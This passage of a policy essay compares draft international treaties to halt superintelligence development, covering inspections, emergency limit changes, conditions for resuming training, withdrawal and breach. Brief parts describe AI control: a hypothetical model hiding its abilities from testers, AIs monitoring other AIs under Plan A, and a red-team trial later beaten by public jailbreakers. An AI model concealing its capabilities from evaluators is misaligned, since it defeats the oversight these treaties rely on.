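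The presumption's lower threshold is also unclear. It applies to development that violates "the limits described in Article IV". The bans above 10^24 FLOP for training and 10^23 for post-training are clearly limits. A run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval, and an accuser could call that a limit too. Under that reading, a student who trained a model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP on 16 H100s for two weeks without approval would be presumed to be pursuing superintelligence. The requirement that Protective Actions be proportionate should rule out an air strike in such a case, but a clearer definition of the limits would be a safer protection.

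In the warehouse dispute, the presumption may not help the United States. It depends on Article IV, which covers training, while the photographs suggest a breach of Article V, which covers the location of chips, and cannot show whether the chips have trained anything. The United States would still have to argue that China was aiming at superintelligence, perhaps on the grounds that there is little other reason to hide 10,000 H100s. China could reply that it had hidden them for military secrecy and used them only to run existing models. The treaty could extend the presumption to large concealed clusters, but a smaller cluster that an official had forgotten should not count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

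### Limits that change overnight

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size at which a chip cluster is covered, or the boundaries of restricted research. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The power exists because a new algorithm might make a permitted training run dangerous, and two governments might take weeks to agree on a response.

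It is unclear whether an emergency change would last even 30 days if one of the two governments opposed it. Article III gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. If that veto covers emergency changes, China, for example, could cancel one the day it was made. If it does not, an emergency limit would bind both powers for a month even if either objected, which would be unusual in this agreement. The article does not forbid the Director-General from reissuing an expired change for another 30 days, so either government might well insist that the veto applies to emergency changes.

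A lawful training run can become a breach if the Director-General lowers the threshold for approval while the run is under way. For example, the threshold might fall from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP when a laboratory is halfway through an unapproved run of 8 × 10^21 FLOP. The run needed no approval when it started, but it is now above the threshold without authorisation, and a hostile government might invoke the presumption about superintelligence. A run that ended the day before the change would be in a better position, because the agreement does not make changes retroactive.

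Chip owners could have the same problem. If the Director-General lowered the threshold for a covered cluster from 16 H100-equivalents to eight, a university with 12 H100s would have a cluster that belonged in a declared site. The original 120-day period for moving chips runs from the agreement's entry into force and would be long over, so the government would be in breach at once. The rule might lapse before the chips were moved.

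A grace period is the usual remedy, but one that applied to everyone could defeat the purpose of an emergency power. In two extra days, 16 H100s could perform only about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, but 100,000 H100s could finish 17 training runs of 10^24 FLOP each. A better rule would require developers to pause as soon as they learn of the rule change, and would treat a run as a breach only if they continue it. Owners could have longer to move their clusters if they switched them off in the meantime. National laws would also have to let regulators apply such changes within hours, which many parliaments would be reluctant to allow.

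### The warehouse under the other drafts

In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an International Superintelligence Agency takes the place of MIRI's coalition. Its Executive Council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which have no veto, and ten countries elected for two-year terms. On matters of substance, the council seeks consensus for up to 24 hours, then decides by majority vote. China would have one of the 15 votes on whether to inspect the warehouse and, later, on whether China had broken the treaty.

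The number of votes required is open to dispute. Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which suggests eight votes. But the council can meet with ten members, and its general rule counts only those present and voting, so six votes might be enough. If the inspection passed by seven votes to three, China could call it invalid. China must also approve the inspectors, as in MIRI's version, so it could still obstruct a visit it could no longer veto.

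The book's draft also handles information differently. The agency keeps details of declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation, in which case it must give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. The rules on Protective Actions are nearly the same as MIRI's, but the council reports its review to a conference in which every party has a vote, so an American strike on a warehouse that had no part in a violation could lead to a formal finding against the United States.

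This is a better procedure for reaching a ruling, but it requires larger concessions from the United States and China, the two governments that matter most. Eight countries could vote to send inspectors into an American military site over Washington's objection. The book acknowledges that some states might not trust an international body with so much authority, and suggests a narrower treaty between the United States and China as an alternative, which MIRI's agreement took up. Even a neutral finding may not make a state comply. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted in 2021 to suspend some of Syria's rights, but Syria still did not fully declare its weapons programme while Bashar al-Assad remained in power.

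Miotti and Wasil's treaty has no procedure for finding a breach. States must report the locations of "large concentrations" of advanced chips, but the treaty does not define "large", so one state could not prove that another had crossed a limit. The parties only promise to negotiate a protocol for independent investigators. Article XII sends disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means of the parties' choice, but it sets no deadline and appoints no one to settle the dispute if talks fail.

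The treaty requires each state to report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, but only by "an individual or group", which may not include a government. Even if the Security Council took up the case, China could veto sanctions or a compulsory inspection. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) attributes the council's troubles to its design, which gives permanent members a veto on all non-procedural matters. Security Council Report (2026), a research organisation that follows the council, expects the veto to remain because every permanent member would have to ratify its removal.

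ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, starts with national agencies that would license and supervise developers. If the warehouse belonged to a private company hiding from Beijing, a Chinese regulator could investigate it and might welcome the photographs. If the government owned the warehouse, the regulator would be investigating the government it works for. The international institutions that the plan would add in its second phase would face the same choice between a veto that shields the strongest members and a vote that may keep them from joining. The institutes in *International Agreements on AI Safety* judge risk by testing models, which they could not do with a photograph of a roof.

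| Question | MIRI's agreement | The book's draft | Miotti and Wasil's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order an inspection? | The United States and China together | A majority of a 15-member council | Nobody, until the parties negotiate a protocol |
| Can China block it? | Yes, by voting no | Not by its vote, but it must approve the inspectors | Yes, by withholding consent |
| Who can find a breach? | The United States and China together | A majority of the council | Nobody under the treaty |
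| How soon must China explain? | Within 5 days | Within 5 days | No deadline |
| Can the United States act alone? | Yes, on credible evidence | Yes, on credible evidence | The treaty has no such provision |

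## When development may resume

Letting a developer resume is harder than ordering it to stop. A regulator can order a stop by checking a FLOP count, but before development resumes, someone has to judge whether the next step is safe. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls the power to stop development "red-lighting" and the power to approve it "green-lighting", and expects countries to find green-lighting much harder to share. Officials from several governments could hardly evaluate one model and approve the next without seeing the developer's algorithms and other secrets. A treaty could halt development first and leave approvals for later, but Carlsmith warns that if the halt does not hold everywhere for long, governments may soon need a way to decide what to approve.

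Development could restart in four ways under these proposals. Officials could let a single paused training run continue, the parties could raise the limits, they could end the halt altogether, or one government could leave the agreement or stop complying with it. MIRI's agreement has procedures for restarting a run, raising a limit and withdrawing, but no article sets conditions for ending the halt.

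### Restarting a paused run

Article IV of MIRI's agreement provides for two kinds of pause. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" in an approved run, the Coalition Technical Body can stop that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. If a government discovers a run above the thresholds, it must halt the run, and the developer needs the technical body's approval to resume. The article doesn't define "safe" or set a deadline for a decision, so a class of runs could stay paused for years because one model behaved strangely.

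The article lets the technical body approve the resumption of a run that has already passed 10^24 FLOP, but it also bans all runs of that size. To allow the run to resume, the technical body would presumably have to grant one of the exemptions for safety tests, medicine and similar uses, though the article does not connect the two powers.

The United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, which could discourage pauses. Suppose the technical body pauses a Chinese company's training run because the model seems to be hiding its abilities from testers. China can veto the pause and let training continue. If China accepts the pause and the technical body later clears the run, the United States can veto the clearance and keep the run stopped. A Chinese official who expected that veto would have a good reason to block the pause.

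Carlsmith's concern about secrets applies here too, because the technical body would probably test copies of the model before clearing the run. Article XIII bars governments from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but it lets the technical body give them a summary of the test results. This conflicts with the technical body's duty under Article X to share everything with the United States and China. If Article X prevails, a company that submits its model for testing also gives it to a rival government.

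The Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves these judgements to the safety institutes. Its two conflicting standards matter as much for resuming training as for stopping it. Under the first, the institutes must be convinced that a model is safe, so the developer has to persuade them before it resumes training. Under the second, the institutes need a finding of unacceptable risk to justify the pause, so the developer could demand to resume as soon as the evidence no longer supported that finding.

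### Raising the limits

Under Article XIII of MIRI's agreement, the technical body may test any model from a declared run. The results help it decide whether to change the training limits, the size of a covered chip cluster, the monitoring methods or the boundaries of restricted research. Scher and colleagues also want the body to follow advances in prompting, since a better prompt could make an old model much more capable without new training.

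Such tests can justify lowering a limit more easily than raising it. If a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP can help someone make a dangerous virus, the limit is too high. If it can't, testers have learned little about a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, which the limit prohibits. They could examine models that developers trained above the limit before the agreement, but those would not show what the same computation could produce with newer methods. Exempting one larger model would provide direct evidence, but it would mean taking the risk that the limit is meant to prevent.

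Either council member can veto a change to the thresholds, and larger changes need an amendment, which takes effect when both members agree. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement. But Article XIV does not clearly separate a changed definition, which the technical body can adopt subject to the veto, from a "fundamental" revision, which needs an amendment. Raising the ban's threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP looks like a changed definition, but raising it to 10^30 would effectively end the ban by permitting any run that companies could plausibly attempt.

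The Director-General's emergency power is especially risky if it can raise a limit, and Article III does not rule that out. If a country outside the agreement seemed close to superintelligence, a Director-General might argue that the members had to catch up. The change would lapse after 30 days, but by then 100,000 H100s could have performed about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 260 times the present ban threshold, and the resulting model would still exist. The agreement could prevent this by allowing emergency changes only if they make limits stricter.

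Every three years, the council must invite all parties to a conference to review how the agreement is working. The conference cannot change a limit. Countries outside the council can recommend amendments through the Director-General, but the council need not adopt them, and amendments take effect without those countries' votes. Scher and colleagues modelled these conferences on those of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which take place every five years, but think even three years may be too long for AI.

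### MIRI's possible conditions for ending the halt

MIRI's agreement has no end date. In the accompanying report, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that governments might set for lifting the restrictions. One is that alignment research, the study of how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, is a strong field with a record of solving problems over several years. Others are a consensus that alignment methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and instability between states.

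A record of success, which sounds like the most concrete of these conditions, might not carry over to superintelligence, though ten years of it would be encouraging. Scher and colleagues themselves expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. During the halt, researchers would mostly work with older models and with new ones below the limit. A better condition would require researchers to catch and correct models that other teams had deliberately made deceptive. Plan A would have researchers create such models under close guard.

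Even without training limits, building superintelligence would remain illegal, because Article I forbids the parties to develop it "by any means". The council would have to amend that article as well, which the United States and China could do by agreeing with each other. It is less clear that they could terminate the agreement for everyone. Finke quotes Article 54 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a treaty to be terminated under its own provisions or with the consent of all the parties. MIRI's text has no termination clause, so a third country that still feared superintelligence could argue that the two powers needed its consent.

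### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, had tens of thousands of signatures by late that year. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Both conditions must be met before the ban is lifted, but the Statement does not require a government to lift it once they are. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text.

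The Statement does not name anyone to certify a consensus. Suppose the 70,000 or so people who attend the main AI conferences were surveyed about a proposed superintelligence, and 85 percent called the design safe. Its developer would claim a broad consensus. But a critic might find that many of the 85 percent hoped to work on the project, and that most alignment specialists were among the other 15 percent.

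Governments could instead appoint a scientific panel, as they did for climate change. On the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, scientists assess the research, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line, by consensus. If an AI treaty copied this procedure, any one government could block the finding that scientists agreed.

Public buy-in is easier to measure in some countries than in others. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports the organisers' polling, in which 64 percent agreed with the Statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. That polling measured support for imposing a ban, so to lift one, governments would need to hold a new poll, set a required level of support and decide which countries' citizens to include. China restricts independent polling on political questions, so other governments might have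 to rely on Beijing's account of Chinese public opinion.

### Periods, proofs and schedules

The 20-year target in *A Narrow Path* gives governments a rough idea of how long they would have to wait, but researchers might not have learned to make AI safe by design by then. In that case, a government that resumed development just because 20 years had passed would do so without the safety the plan was meant to achieve.

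Finke reads the 2023 version of Aguirre's essay as offering no way for development to resume, but the 2025 version lets a treaty agency raise the caps if developers prove that larger systems are safe. How hard this is depends on what counts as proof. An agency that demanded a mathematical guarantee might never raise the caps, while one that accepted a well-documented safety case might do so within a few years.

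Plan A has the most detailed schedule. Its shared ceiling on AI capabilities starts to rise in the early 2030s and reaches the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s. The case for letting it rise that far rests mainly on containment. According to *Introducing Plan A*, guards search people entering and leaving the data centres, AIs from other companies and countries monitor the models' actions, and testers keep trying to break the security. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the next step requires trusting the AIs themselves.

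In the scenario, that trust comes around 2040. Once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, governments give them control over nuclear weapons and similar powers, while humans continue to run everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though that timing is partly for the sake of the story. If the AIs advised waiting until 2100 to be sure, *Introducing Plan A* recommends doing so. The decision to build superintelligence would then rest partly on the AIs' judgement, so if people were wrong about the AIs' alignment, the advice about when to proceed could also be unreliable.

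### Finke's comparison of exits

Finke compares seven ways to relax or end a limit on training computation. He assumes that China and the NATO members have signed, that some less advanced countries have not, and that nobody can remotely switch off another member's chips. Each option is graded, in descending order of importance, on how accurately it tracks the real risk, how much sovereignty it leaves the parties, how easily they can verify it, and whether past treaties offer a precedent for it.

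| Way to relax or end the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition in the text | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
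| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions specified later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

Preparedness is the only option that scores high on accuracy. It includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI-assisted attacks or sudden unemployment. An expert council could judge it by estimating the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Finke expects governments to dislike this, because the experts might be more or less cautious than they are, or weigh unemployment against extinction differently.

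The council could also apply narrower tests, but these can mislead. Finke describes a published trial in which people spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. Nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. In a later challenge open to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Under a treaty that required only the first trial, the system would have counted as robust.

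An absence of incidents is weaker evidence than its medium grade suggests. Finke cites a repository that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A year without incidents under the agreement might only mean that nobody had built the dangerous systems yet, and someone who wanted the limits to last could cause an incident on purpose. If resumption had to wait for a global project, any country whose membership was essential could also prolong the halt by staying out.

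Finke therefore recommends limiting development for five years and using that time to decide how to relax the limits. A new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, which must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would have to accept these conditions, so the organisation could not impose rules that were too strict or too lax. If the parties had not settled on conditions after five years, they could agree to a two-year extension or end the agreement.

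The idea comes from the ozone treaties. In 1985, countries signed a convention that mainly committed them to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding restrictions two years later. Finke would impose the restrictions first, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, and leave only the conditions for lifting them until later.

A member could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke's example is an outside country that obtains enough chips to match the leading members. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. This notice period is at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

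### Who benefits from a deadlock

Finke's plan has no clear rule for what happens if the parties can't agree on either the conditions for resuming or an extension. The agreement is supposed to end after five years, so the limits would presumably lapse, and a country that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal and wait. Under MIRI's agreement, the limits stay unless both council members agree to raise them, so either one could keep the halt in place indefinitely by refusing.

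| Proposal | Condition for going further | Who decides | Result of a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | None in the articles | The United States and China together | The limits stay |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named | The ban stays |
| Aguirre | Proof that larger systems are safe | The treaty's agency | The caps stay |
| Plan A | Confidence in containment, then in alignment | The United States and China together | The ceiling stays while the deal lasts |
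| Finke | Conditions proposed by a new organisation | The parties | The limits apparently lapse |

MIRI's default is safer if the evidence is unclear, but it also lets each power withhold its vote to win unrelated concessions. If the technical body concluded that a larger training run was safe, China could demand a concession over Taiwan before voting for it. The agreement does not require members to explain their votes. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of members approve the next phase, which would stop a small country from blocking approval to win concessions. It would not stop the United States or China from doing so, since neither would be likely to join without a place in that subset.

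Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for resuming open because nobody knows how difficult alignment will be. They think a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they prefer an agreement that can last decades but that leaders can end early. Conditions written today could also become obsolete, or give companies years to prepare for tests that no longer measure the danger. Finke adds that governments could set better conditions after seeing how the limits affect safety research.

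Conditions fixed in advance would make the agreement easier to defend at home, since a legislature could see what would end a costly ban. Researchers would also know what to work on, and governments would find it harder to invent new objections. Finke reports that some people see the lack of agreement on how a ban would end as a barrier to any treaty.

Waiting also has risks. *Introducing Plan A* warns that better chips and algorithms could eventually let people train dangerous models on academic hardware, making secret work nearly impossible to rule out. The world would also remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats that safe AI might reduce. The paper gives both as reasons to delay superintelligence for decades at most. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the safety work done during a slowdown matters more than how long the slowdown lasts,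 so a ten-year pause isn't necessarily better than a five-year one.

A treaty could specify the procedure while leaving the scientific tests open. For example, it could appoint a panel to publish an assessment of the evidence every year, require the council to vote on any proposed increase in the limits within 90 days, and require governments that vote no to give their reasons. The existing limits would stay in force during the dispute. Each power would keep its veto but would find it more embarrassing to use it to win an unrelated concession.

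### Leaving the agreement

Article XV of MIRI's agreement lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Many arms-control treaties use the same wording. The party must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Under most treaties, a country that leaves may then do what the treaty had forbidden. MIRI's text is meant to prevent this. During the year of notice, the departing country must help the others certify that it will be unable to train or deploy systems above the limits. It must either move its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, under an arrangement for their control that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal rules they found in earlier treaties. The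 United States could therefore leave lawfully only by giving up most of its AI industry, and it would still face Protective Actions if it worked on superintelligence afterwards.

These terms strengthen the veto on higher limits, because a government frustrated by it has no attractive way to leave the treaty. They might also encourage that government to leave unlawfully. Article XV does not make withdrawal conditional on surrendering the chips, so a country whose data centres were still running after 12 months could claim that it had left and had no further obligations. The other countries would reply that it still had to surrender the chips.

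North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that such an argument may have little effect. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, reversed the decision before it took effect, and withdrew in 2003. The United States and some other countries consider it in violation of the treaty, but it has built nuclear weapons anyway. Scher and colleagues accept that legal barriers may fail for AI too. They suggest that American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, or that new chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing the chips' licences.

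A withdrawal could also give one country control of the agreement. If China left and no other country had joined the council, the United States would be the only member and could amend any article by itself. It could raise or abolish the limits while China was still obliged to give up its chips. Until it changed the limits, no member could start a run above 10^22 FLOP, because Article IV requires written approval from a Chinese inspector. The drafters could avoid both problems by naming a replacement for any founding member that leaves and freezing the limits until the replacement takes its seat.

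### Resuming because a rival cheated

Suppose the United States proves that China has secretly trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. Article XI lets the council respond, and Article XII lets the United States act against the Chinese site. Neither article specifies whether American companies may then exceed the limits too.

Governments have claimed this kind of release before. In 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, citing a material breach by Russia, and left the treaty six months later. In 2023 Russia alleged American non-compliance with New START and announced that it was suspending its participation, although the treaty had no suspension clause.

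The default rule is in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Article 60 applies to a "material breach", which means rejecting a treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured party may invoke the breach to terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it.

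When a treaty has more than two parties, the others can agree unanimously to suspend or terminate it, either for the violator alone or for everyone. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of every party. The lawyers who prepared the convention gave disarmament treaties as an example, because a country that stays disarmed while a rival secretly rearms is in danger whatever the other members do.

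MIRI's agreement seems to fit that description. A secret training run of 10^26 FLOP would almost certainly be a material breach, while a forgotten cluster of 24 chips probably would not. The undeclared warehouse from the earlier dispute is harder to classify, but the United States could argue that it was a material breach even if nobody had trained a model there, because honest registration is essential to the agreement. If that argument was right, the United States could suspend its own training limit, and so could every other member not in breach. A secret run by one country might therefore give a hundred others a legal argument for training above the limit.

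China could object that Articles XI and XII of the draft treaty already provide the remedies for a breach, since Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not override a treaty's own rules on breach. The United States could answer that Articles XI and XII do not rule out suspension, because they do not mention it. Under the convention, a country that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the others and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. A government that expected its rival to have a superintelligence within weeks would surely claim that exception.

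Finke suggests that a non-member's realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. But that article covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and Scher and colleagues discuss outside projects at length, so such a change would be hard to call unforeseen. A member that wanted to escape the agreement's limits would have a better case under the withdrawal clause, which requires it to give a year's notice and give up chips.

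The drafters could add a sentence stating that one party's breach does not permit any other party to exceed the training limits. A country harmed by the breach could still suspend other duties. For example, the United States could stop selling chips to China and stop requiring a Chinese inspector's approval for American runs below 10^24 FLOP. The added sentence would suit a government that shared MIRI's view of the danger, because a second country exceeding the limits in secret would not make the first country's breach less dangerous. A government that mainly feared losing to China might refuse to sign without the right to resume development after a breach.
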